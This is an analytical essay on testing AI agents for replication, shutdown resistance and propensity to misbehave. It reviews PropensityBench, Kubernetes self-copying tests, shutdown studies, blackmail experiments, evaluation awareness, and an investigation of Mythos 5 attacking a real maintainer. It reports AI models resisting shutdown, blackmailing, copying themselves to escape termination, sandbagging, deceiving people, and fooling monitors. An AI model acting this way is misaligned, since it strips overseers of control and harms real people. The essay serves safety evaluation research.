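A useful study of autonomy would run perhaps 20 or more models on two or three replication tests and two or three shutdown-resistance tests. Replication scores mostly reflect what a model can do and shutdown scores what it tends to do, so one shouldn't expect them to agree. Averaging them into a single "autonomy score" would hide which models are both able to replicate and inclined to resist control, the combination that matters most. The study should also repeat each test with different wording, since wording can affect measures of what a model tends to do.

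### What a report should state

There is no settled standard yet for reporting these results. NIST took comments on a draft guide until the end of March 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Li and colleagues propose eight items that every agent-safety benchmark should report, including variation over several runs with 95% confidence intervals and a check of any model used as a judge. Kaur's template for reporting that a test found nothing has more than 20 fields, including several that most evaluators would struggle to fill in with confidence, such as the odds of danger before the test.

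A shorter list covers most of what a reader needs to judge a result:

- the number of scenarios, how many are variants of one another, and the number of runs of each;
- the successes and failures on each scenario, including any runs that staff excluded or restarted, and why;
- whether the average describes only these scenarios or others like them, with a confidence interval that treats runs of the same scenario as related;
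- for a result of zero, the upper limit, what counted as one trial, and whether the test could find the ability in a model known to have it;
- the versions of the model, scaffold and judge, and how much the judge's scores vary on the same transcripts;
- the rule for choosing which runs to report, fixed before anyone saw the results.

The best score from several runs can be misleading. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main comparison, 10 of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on using data, and those 10 included the seven highest scores. Excluding them lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770 (guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1) but hardly changed the differences between the averages.

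Developers often don't report the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. Kaur looked at nine public safety documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave both. That result, from Anthropic's report on its early model Claude 2, was 4 flagged prompts out of 328. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the report didn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so a reader can't work out how often a user would receive one.

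For the 12-scenario example, a good report might state that the agent succeeded in 60 of 120 runs, always on four scenarios, never on four, and half the time on the other four. The agent's estimated success rate on scenarios of this kind is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 77%. Treating the runs as independent would give an interval from 41% to 59%.

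## Testing what a model tends to do, and what it does when it suspects a test

Evaluators use propensity scenarios to find out how often an agent would do something nobody asked it to do, such as copy itself to a new server.

In a propensity scenario, the agent gets an ordinary goal, such as restoring a customer's files before a deadline. It has an acceptable way to reach the goal and a tempting but unacceptable one, such as using a colleague's password. Nobody tells it to do the unacceptable thing, whereas in a capability task the evaluator tells the agent to do the risky thing.

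METR treats refusals as faults in a capability test, but in a propensity test they are results, and training the model not to refuse would remove the behavior that evaluators want to measure.

As in the unresolved mailbox runs, an agent may also leave the password alone only because it didn't notice it or couldn't work out how to use it. One way to rule this out is to give the agent a harmful tool that always works.

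### PropensityBench

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave each agent a job and two simulated tools for finishing it. The instructions named the harmful tool, forbade its use and explained the damage it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, with a note that the fault was in the underlying system, so the agent had to either break the rule or leave the job unfinished.

The benchmark has 979 scenarios in four areas: cybersecurity, biological security, chemical security and self-proliferation. The 199 self-proliferation scenarios cover behaviour such as an agent acquiring resources, making complete copies of itself and avoiding detection. Each of the 979 scenarios comes in six versions, one for each kind of pressure, which makes 5,874 tests. The pressures are lack of time, financial loss, scarce resources, threats to the agent's own survival, offers of more power,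 and hints that nobody is checking its work.

In each test the agent receives up to 12 increasingly severe messages, the last of them from senior executives. It gets up to 12 turns before the first message and another 12 after each one. The score is the percentage of tests in which the agent used the harmful tool at any point.

| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless-sounding tool name | Self-proliferation only, full pressure |
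|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% | 21.2% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% | 90.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved almost identically without pressure and very differently with it, so a test without pressure would have missed the difference. Knowledge of the rules doesn't explain the scores, because when Sehwag and colleagues asked the 12 models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tools, more than 99% of the answers were "no".

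The full-pressure scores look worse partly because of how the benchmark counts. An agent that refuses through 12 rounds and gives in on the 13th gets the same mark as one that breaks the rule immediately. An agent with an independent 10% chance of giving in on each of 13 rounds would give in at some point in about 75% of tests. The rise from no pressure to full pressure therefore combines the effect of pressure with the effect of having more chances to give in. Many harmful calls came straight after a pressure message (over 90% for some models), but a neutral reminder might have prompted some of these too. Sending 12 neutral reminders to a comparison group would separate the two effects.

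The harmful tool was also easier to use, because it needed no inputs, while an agent often had to look up several facts before calling the safe one. Outside the benchmark, an agent would usually have to find the harmful option itself. The scores are therefore better for comparing how models behave when given the same easy harmful option than for predicting how often they would misbehave in real use. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores shouldn't be applied to current models.

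### Copying to avoid termination

A February 2026 test by Liu, Yu and colleagues, reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, comes closer to the replication scenario. The agents ran on Kubernetes, software that starts, stops and moves programs across a group of machines. An automated process kept shutting down running instances of the agent's service, including any new ones started within the same deployment. To escape, the agent had to set up a separate deployment of itself.

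Of 21 model variants, 14 never did this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it in 70% of runs, DeepSeek-V3 in 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%. Several others, including Qwen-2.5-72b, kept adding instances to the original deployment, which kept disappearing.

These numbers are weak evidence of a survival instinct, because copying was the obvious way for the agent to follow its instructions. Its "primary mission" was to keep its service continuously available. It was told that the number of instances might fall, and that it must then take appropriate measures to keep the service running. The instructions didn't mention copying. Liu and colleagues label the final stage, in which the agent sets up the separate deployment, "task completion".

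The 70% figure is therefore mostly evidence of capability, and it is rather imprecise. All the percentages are multiples of ten, which suggests ten runs per model. If so, seven successes are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%.

Overuse is somewhat better evidence of propensity, since nobody asked for more copies than the job needed. Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded three instances in 90% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 80%, although the instructions set no limit. The researchers report that, in an earlier version of the experiment, a threat of shutdown could revive a model's intention to replicate even when the prompt prohibited replication. A good propensity test would build on that version by telling the agent that the reductions were authorised, giving it an acceptable option such as notifying an administrator, and seeing whether it copied itself anyway.

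### Small changes in wording

The PropensityBench column with harmless-sounding names shows how much a tool's name can affect a model's score. In one scenario, the researchers renamed a tool from "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" to "enable_direct_log_access_mode" without changing what it did or the warnings in the instructions. Across the benchmark, such changes raised o4-mini's score from 15.8% to 59.3% but Gemini 2.0 Flash's by less than one percentage point. As a result, o4-mini looks far safer than Gemini 2.0 Flash when the tools have alarming names, but the gap is much smaller when the names sound harmless.

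Prompts that stress the importance of a goal can have an even larger effect. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes work by a Google DeepMind team in which scheming and sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when the team removed such language from the prompts. The team noted that businesses almost never write prompts that way. However, a group from Berkeley and Santa Cruz says it used no goal-emphasising language in its experiments, and Gemini 3 Flash still disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI agent it had worked well with.

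A propensity score from a single prompt is hard to interpret. Evaluators should write several versions of each scenario before seeing any results, keep the temptation the same in each, and report the spread of the scores as well as the average.

### Self-preservation or unclear instructions?

The longest argument about wording concerns shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews what he considers the most comprehensive study, by Schlatter and colleagues. They gave 13 models maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut the model down. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

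These prompts did not tell the models to accept a shutdown. Adding that instruction reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling the models that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced Grok 4's resistance to 2%.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argue in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025) that results like these come from confusion about priorities. They rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted the model as compliant only if it requested the next problem immediately, so saving its answers first counted as a failure. With no advance warning, it complied by this strict measure in 7% of 1,000 runs. Compliance rose to 84% when the prompt told it to allow a shutdown, and to 100% when the prompt also made clear that allowing a shutdown mattered more than the maths and that the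 model should keep requesting problems.

The model still complied with shutdown 100% of the time when researchers told it that it would be wiped and replaced. It also always complied under the original instructions if the shutdown came after it had finished the maths. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted in both cases, but one that was trying to finish the maths had no reason to.

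The models' reasoning supports this account. In 89% of the runs where Gemini had received the warning and still didn't comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concede that the models could still have a mild preference for survival, which this test is too noisy to measure, and that their instructions might fail in a modified version of the test.

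Critics replied that a model can be dangerous without a survival instinct. Staying on is useful for almost any goal, so a capable agent will tend to avoid shutdown unless something outweighs that reason. Explicit instructions currently do, but developers can't write one for every harmful shortcut an agent might find useful. One critic predicted that a general instruction to obey the user's intent wouldn't have stopped the model from resisting shutdown. A defender of the DeepMind result agreed, arguing that the model didn't know what the user intended in such a strange situation.

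The two sides largely agree about what happened but disagree about how well it can be fixed. Resistance to shutdown in a maths test is a problem with how the instructions were worded if developers can reliably tell an agent which rules override its task. Otherwise, it is an early and fairly harmless example of a general problem. Testing general instructions in many different situations where an agent has a reason to break them would help settle this more than further rewording the shutdown prompt.

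The blackmail in Anthropic's experiments is harder to explain as the result of a conflict with an assigned task. In the best-known version, Claude read fictional company emails, learned that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and threatened to reveal the affair. Most models still used blackmail when Anthropic gave them no explicit goal and told them that their replacement would have the same aims. Anthropic couldn't say how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation, from faulty reasoning about the company's interests, or from suspicion of the setup.

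Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but thinks this is far from showing that they would resist in a catastrophe. The maths test was a single task that involved no serious harm, and most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4. These are good reasons not to extrapolate far, but weaker reasons to ignore the result, because users rarely write instructions as clear as the ones that finally worked.

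### How evaluators detect suspicion

Gemini's musings about a puzzle are a mild case of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. This can distort results, because an agent may behave better if it thinks someone is watching or worse if it thinks nobody can get hurt.

Evaluators can look for suspicion with the same kinds of monitors and probes they use for sandbagging. However, monitors miss anything the model doesn't write down, and outside evaluators often lack the access to a model's internals that probes need. Evaluators can also ask the model afterwards, but as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, a model that recognises a test when asked may not have recognised it while working.

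In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) used the questioning method on 12 models. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind it was reading. They scored the answers by AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from each of the three big developers scored higher than its predecessors.

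Measuring how well a model recognises tests also requires checking how often it mistakes real use for a test. In one experiment in *EvalDetectBench*, models labelled roughly half of the coding sessions drawn from real use as tests. The writing style of the model in the transcript also affected their judgements, since every model found Claude's conversations more like real use than those of GPT or Gemini. The choice of questions could change a model's score by up to 0.08. These effects are about as large as many of the differences between models, so small differences in published awareness scores are weak evidence that one model is more aware of tests than another.

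Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, give more recent rates from simulated cybersecurity challenges that they ran at AISI. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote, correctly, that the results of its actions were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and six other models in fewer than 10% each. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Neither figure measures exactly how often the model suspected a test during the runs, because the 2% leaves out suspicions that it didn't write down and the 45% may include some that the question prompted.

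*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge an Anthropic model's alignment because the model's outputs so often expressed suspicion of being tested that the results were not reliable.

### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

Comparing runs in which the agent voiced suspicion with runs in which it didn't can show a large difference even if suspicion has no effect.

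Pooling runs from different versions of a scenario can make suspicion appear to reduce misbehaviour when it has no effect. For example, an evaluator might run a crude version 50 times and a realistic version 50 times. Agents become suspicious in 80% of the crude runs and 20% of the realistic ones. They misbehave in 10% of the crude runs and 40% of the realistic ones, whether or not they are suspicious. When the runs are pooled, agents misbehave in about 8 of the 50 suspicious runs (16%) and about 17 of the 50 unsuspicious runs (34%). The whole difference arises because 40 of the suspicious runs come from the crude version and 40 of the unsuspicious runs come from the realistic one.

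Considering a harmful action can also lead an agent to suspect a test. For example, an agent that is already considering blackmail may start to wonder why such a convenient opportunity has appeared. An agent that examines its situation carefully may also be more likely both to spot a test and to notice that an action would hurt someone.

To show that suspicion of a test causes a model to behave differently, researchers have to change the suspicion and keep everything else the same. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress voiced suspicion. In some tempting scenarios, this made the model more likely to misbehave. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined models that underperformed after reasoning about being tested. When the researchers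 replaced that reasoning with ordinary reasoning, the models went back to answering correctly in 2,402 of 2,419 cases.

But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' stated suspicion of being tested had only a limited effect on their behaviour. The effect seems to depend on the model and the situation, so evaluators have to check it for the test they are using. Changing a model's internal activity to alter its suspicion may also affect its caution or competence. Applying a random change of the same size to a comparison group would show how much any such disturbance affects behaviour.

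A model that misbehaves less often than others in tests may be better behaved or better at recognising tests. AISI tested whether models would continue an attempt at sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. AISI urges caution partly because either explanation could account for Opus 4.7's result.

### More realistic tests and their limits

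Evaluators can try to remove the signs that a scenario is a test. A scenario written by hand often contains too few irrelevant files, or a temptation that appears at exactly the right moment. OpenAI researchers have proposed starting from real conversations. They delete the model's last response and have the model under test write a new one, so the user and the problem are real.

This leaves its own traces. When *EvalDetectBench* replaced up to the last nine messages, the model family that had written the original conversation still affected how test-like the result seemed. Agents add a further difficulty, because once an agent does something the original model didn't do, the evaluator has to supply a response that the real environment never gave.

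Monitoring agents in real use avoids the need to simulate that use in a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic added a 24-hour alignment review before using Mythos Preview widely inside the company. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use, partly because long runs on a network are hard to reproduce in a short review. But a problem first detected in real use may be found too late to prevent harm.

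Better imitations could also backfire, because an agent that has met many convincing simulations has some reason to doubt that real people are real. In AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 referred to a real open-source maintainer as a "persona" while trying to deceive them.

### Replaying the July attack

AISI published Järviniemi and colleagues' investigation of this behaviour on 23 October 2026. The researchers wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake. If it had, clear evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it.

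They took the record of the run up to just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and had the history summarized, as scaffolds normally do in long runs. They replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "persona", with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it direct questions. Another program simulated the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

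With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but its behaviour didn't change. Even with all 16 clarifications, it carried on with the attack or prepared to in all 25 runs. Only a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" made a large difference, and the model still continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%, 95% confidence interval about 3% to 31%).

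Unclear instructions might explain part of this, as in the shutdown tests. The edited summary contradicted itself, which Mythos 5 noticed, and limits on a task would normally come from the user or developer rather than from the agent's own notes. The model was also halfway through an attack, so the experiment measured whether it would stop an attack rather than start one. But contradictory notes don't explain why it kept attacking in situations where it said, when asked, that a real person would get hurt.

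Five of the six other models in the main comparison showed the same gap: Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The sixth, Opus 5.5, never continued the attack. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The researchers suggest that alignment training may carry over well to answering questions and less well to long, difficult tasks. They can't test this without knowing how the developers trained the models, but it fits the earlier evidence that an agent's answers outside a task poorly predict what it does during the task.

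### Bad reasons for a convenient belief

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that the maintainer was simulated. They judged 15 kinds of argument clearly invalid, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file called CLAUDE.md, which contains instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, as a sign that the target was planted, but many ordinary programmers have such a file. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the designers must control the maintainer. This argument is circular because it assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was synthetic, although 2026 was the correct year.

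Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches conclusions partly because they would let it finish the task. One of their arguments is that every invalid reason supported the convenient conclusion, that the maintainer was simulated. This argument is weaker than it sounds because the maintainer was real, so a model had good evidence for the truth and little except bad reasons for the opposite. A fairer test would include cases in which believing that someone is simulated makes the task harder.

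Two other findings are better evidence. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable models from the same developer, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. As it continued with the task, it also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated, although it had found no new evidence for this.

Many attacks involved no such argument. Possible harm to real people or systems appeared in the written reasoning in only 11% to 57% of the runs where the attack continued, depending on the model. Both patterns make automated monitoring harder. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's own incidents, because the reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

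### A hundred simulated challenges

To see whether the July attack was a fluke, the researchers built 100 new scenarios. Each gave the agent a cybersecurity challenge with a stated target and a summary of earlier attempts that had failed. An AI model simulated everything the agent could reach. The researchers counted how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

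| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short in other runs | Wrote that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
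| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

The July attack clearly wasn't a one-time event for Mythos 5. Of the two models with zeros at the bottom of the table, Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that it couldn't see how to carry one out, so a more capable model with GPT-5.5's tendencies might well attack. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because it reasoned at such length that 153 of its 200 runs hit the limit on how much text it could take in.

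The models Anthropic released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real. The researchers also noticed in the replays that Opus 5.5 tended to hold back after reasoning that it might be in an alignment test.

All of this evidence comes from cybersecurity challenges with the usual cyber safeguards switched off. Opus 5 simulated the environments and classified the results, although it was also one of the models being tested. People, or a model from another developer, could reclassify a sample to check whether this affected the results.

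### Does misbehaviour in a suspected simulation count?

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation. The natural objection is that destroying a simulated company hurts nobody, and that robbing a bank in a video game doesn't make the player a bank robber.

They reply that the model can be wrong about what is simulated, as it was in July. They also cite OpenAI's finding that signs of simulation awareness appeared in 0.76% of its internal traffic, even though that traffic was real work. At that rate, a million runs would include 7,600 with such signs.

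Whether this reply succeeds depends on how often an agent mistakes reality for a simulation. The rate of harm in real situations is:

r = q × a + (1 − q) × b

- r is the chance that the agent acts harmfully in a real situation like the one in the test.
- q is the chance that it wrongly believes the real situation is simulated.
- a is the chance that it acts harmfully when it believes this.
- b is the chance that it acts harmfully when it doesn't.

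Simulated tests can help estimate a and b. They can't measure q, because q is about mistakes in real situations.

GPT-6 Astra attempted attacks in 32% of test runs and called its tool results fabricated in 89%. Suppose all the attempted attacks happened in those 89% of runs. Then a is about 36% and b is zero, so the real-world rate of harm would be about 0.3% if q were 0.76%, and about 18% if q were 50%. If belief made no difference to the model's behaviour, the rate would be 32%. The same test result is therefore compatible with real-world rates that differ by a factor of more than 100.

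Evaluators would therefore be wrong either to discard the 32% or to treat it as a forecast. OpenAI's 0.76% is probably far too low a value of q for cybersecurity exercises, where real and simulated systems often run alongside each other and an agent can easily confuse them.

The recommendation is most convincing for Mythos 5. It rarely called its tool results fabricated, and in the replays it kept attacking under conditions in which it could say that the target was real. If its beliefs about what is simulated also shift towards whatever helps with the task, q will be highest where an attack would be useful. For GPT-6 Astra, which correctly recognised that its results were invented, the attacks are good evidence that it will exceed the limits of a task but much weaker evidence that it would knowingly harm a person. The researchers likewise left it out of their main analysis of the replays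 because it was too aware of the simulation, but they point out that its attacks still broke the limits of its task.

When a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence than its bad behaviour. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in three runs of each of the 100 scenarios. Counting each scenario only once, to be cautious, gives an upper limit of about 3% on its attack rate, with 95% confidence. But that limit applies only when the model is as suspicious as it was in the test, and it may be less suspicious several hours into an ordinary job.

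## Moving from test results to a judgement about risk

Evaluators of early agents didn't need to know how the agents were inclined to behave, because the agents were too weak to do serious damage. They could rely on an inability argument, which is an argument that a system is safe in some respect because it can't do what the harm requires. Applied to replication, the argument has four premises:

1. An agent would need certain abilities to spread across the internet, such as obtaining money and installing copies of itself.
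2. An agent with those abilities would pass most of the tests.
3. The evaluators tested the agent at full strength.
4. The agent failed by a wide enough margin that nobody will close the gap before the next test.

If all four premises are true, the agent can't cause this harm before the next test, whatever its propensities. Each kind of testing error gives a reason to doubt a particular premise.

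| Premise | What can make it false |
|---|---|
| The harm requires these abilities | The agent finds a way around one of them, for example because a sympathetic person lends it a server |
| A capable agent would pass | Impossible tasks, scoring programs that reject valid solutions, or too few scenarios |
| The agent was at full strength | Refusals, a poor scaffold, a low token limit or sandbagging |
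| The margin is wide enough | Random variation in the results, better scaffolds, further training, or many copies trying at once |

Errors that only raise scores, such as loopholes in a task, cause false alarms. They don't make a dangerous agent look safe unless evaluators count every run that used a loophole as a failure.

Developers can put rough numbers on the fourth premise. Suppose they retest every six months, and the length of task that agents can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as in METR's latest time horizons. The dangerous level then has to be at least 3.2 times the agent's measured level. If a better scaffold could double the length of task the same model can handle, the factor rises to about 6.3. For a model with published weights, the margin has to cover every improvement people might make for as long as they keep using it, because nobody can recall the weights.

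An argument that an agent is safe can be shaky even when each of its premises is likely to be true. If it depends on four premises, and each has an independent 90% chance of being true, all four hold only 66% of the time. About a third of the time, then, the argument gives no reason to believe the agent is safe. Disaster doesn't necessarily follow in those cases, because the agent may still be incapable, or capable and well behaved.

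An agent could pass every component test without being dangerous, because the tasks are simplified and a less capable agent might pass them too. If an agent passes them all, evaluators lose their argument that it is safe, but they still have no proof that it can replicate.

### A threshold for replication

Soon after the 2023 pilot, a researcher on the team that became METR sketched how capable an agent would have to be before replication became a serious concern. In this scenario, the agent starts in an unmonitored data centre with a virtual machine, internet access, its own weights and scaffold, and a modest amount of money. It crosses the threshold if it can, without help, earn more than it costs to run, buy more computing power, and set up copies of itself with roughly the resources it started with. It must also become plausibly able to withstand attempts to shut it down.

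The researcher simplified the threshold so that a laboratory could, in principle, test for it. The agent has to make only a few copies, and evaluators assume that a few could become many. It has to cope with modest changes, such as a new kind of CAPTCHA or stricter checks at a couple of banks, but not large ones. Evaluators assume that conditions favour the agent wherever a real-world test would be unsafe or impractical.

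Even so, the author thought assessments against the threshold would be hard to reproduce because they would require many judgement calls. Two careful evaluators could watch the same agent and disagree about whether its hiding place was secure enough, or whether a change to a website was a fair obstacle. The assessments would also be expensive. The author therefore proposed replacing them in practice with two lists of specific tasks.

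Almost any agent above the threshold should be able to do the tasks on the first list. These tasks include opening an email account and a cloud account, creating a Bitcoin wallet, and installing the small language model GPT-J on a rented server. Failing them would be good evidence that an agent was below the threshold, but passing them would show very little.

The tasks on the second list are harder. They include building a booking website of the kind a freelance client would pay about $2,000 for, running a model with 30 billion parameters across eight processors, and setting up a server that nobody can trace to the agent. An agent might manage to replicate without being able to do any particular one of these, so evaluators would look at the share of tasks it passed. The author suggested that a developer could commit to keeping its models below some limit, such as half, and that worrying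 results should lead to a closer investigation.

Much of this is now ordinary work for a coding agent, so these lists alone can no longer support an inability argument. The requirement to make a profit is still more useful, because all 15 real businesses that agents started in November 2026 lost money. But those agents had to follow rules about how they sold things, whereas the threshold also counts money from crime.

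### What developers and regulators require

Anthropic included a limit of this kind in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. A model that succeeded on half of a list of autonomy tasks would count as showing early signs of replication. The 2024 version shifted the emphasis to whether a model could automate AI research. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that, in practice, the policy had mainly come into force against misuse. Their report was practice for also assessing the risk from misaligned autonomous actions, which they judged to be "very low, but not fully negligible".

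Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, in which it has to argue that the risk is acceptable. The *Risk Report* (2026) from August covers misalignment in high-stakes settings and automated research separately. Arguing the case in reports lets Anthropic use the best evidence available at the time, but it also leaves more to the company's judgement. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the criticism that version 3 of the policy dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was under control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

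OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, tracked "model autonomy" as one of four risks. The April 2025 version tracks AI self-improvement instead. It moves autonomous replication to a group of research topics that also includes long-range autonomy, sandbagging and undermining safeguards. For these topics, OpenAI commits to developing threat models and tests, but no result automatically requires new safeguards. For the risks it tracks, OpenAI runs automated tests and follows up with deeper investigations when needed.

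Google DeepMind changed its thresholds in a similar way. In May 2024, its Frontier Safety Framework had an autonomy threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. The 2025 versions have thresholds for speeding up or automating AI research, and for "instrumental reasoning", which concerns whether a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. The company regularly runs early-warning tests to detect when a model is getting close to a threshold.

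All three companies have therefore given less weight to replication and more to automated research. One good reason is that an agent able to do AI research could improve every other ability, and could do so inside the company before any release. But an agent might need only ordinary technical skill and a source of money to spread, so a model could become able to replicate without reaching any of the research thresholds.

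The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lists self-replication, deception and power-seeking among the possible sources of loss of control. Developers who sign it must use state-of-the-art evaluations, but can choose among methods ranging from question sets to simulations. They must also try to avoid under-elicitation and sandbagging, allow a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. These duties correspond closely to the last three premises of the inability argument. However, unless regulators examine the choice of tasks, a developer could meet its duty to evaluate with poorly chosen ones.

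### When the tests no longer set a limit

By mid-2026, evaluators were running out of tasks that the strongest models failed. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR couldn't use these tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still thought that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Its evidence included a more open-ended research task, on which the model had chosen poor measures of success, as well as past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

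When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It supplemented this with its own tests, run over ten business days. This is a reasonable way to assess a model when good tests don't exist, though outsiders can't repeat the interview.

Evidence from inside a company can also be poor. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey as part of its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the survey had been the only evidence. It agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of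 public reports of the model automating a key field.

The margin had shrunk by November. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had access to extensive non-public data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

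### Relying on good behaviour and safeguards

If an agent can do what a harm requires, a developer has to argue that it won't, or that something will stop it. Anthropic's August report shows how complicated that argument can become. It makes eight main claims about misalignment, and only the first, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, resembles an argument that the models are unable to cause harm. Most of the others are about how likely various kinds of misalignment are and whether safeguards would prevent the resulting harm.

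One of these claims is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports it with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained these models, and an alignment assessment. Some of this evidence, taken alone, makes hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". The combined evidence supports "very unlikely" only if its parts don't share a weakness. For example, if a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, the assessments of earlier models and of the new one could be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic lists this problem, called evaluation awareness, as one of its four main limitations, along with hidden capabilities, sudden changes as models grow, and misalignment that appears only in certain situations.

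Propensity is also harder than capability to establish by counting runs. A few dozen well-designed runs can show that an agent is far from being able to do something. Showing that an agent would take a catastrophic action in fewer than one in ten million runs requires about 30 million independent runs in which it never takes that action, by the rule given earlier for zero successes. The runs would also have to resemble the situations in which the agent might take the action, and the agent would have to behave as it does when nobody is testing it.

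In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether a model behaves better in general or has only learned to do well on them.

Safeguards are easier to test than motives because people can attack them directly. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort, although current models would find this very hard (METR, 2026). Safeguards also have to be in use, and the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that AI companies have often not deployed them internally (quoted in Gioino, *'We can't trust them completely'*, 2026).

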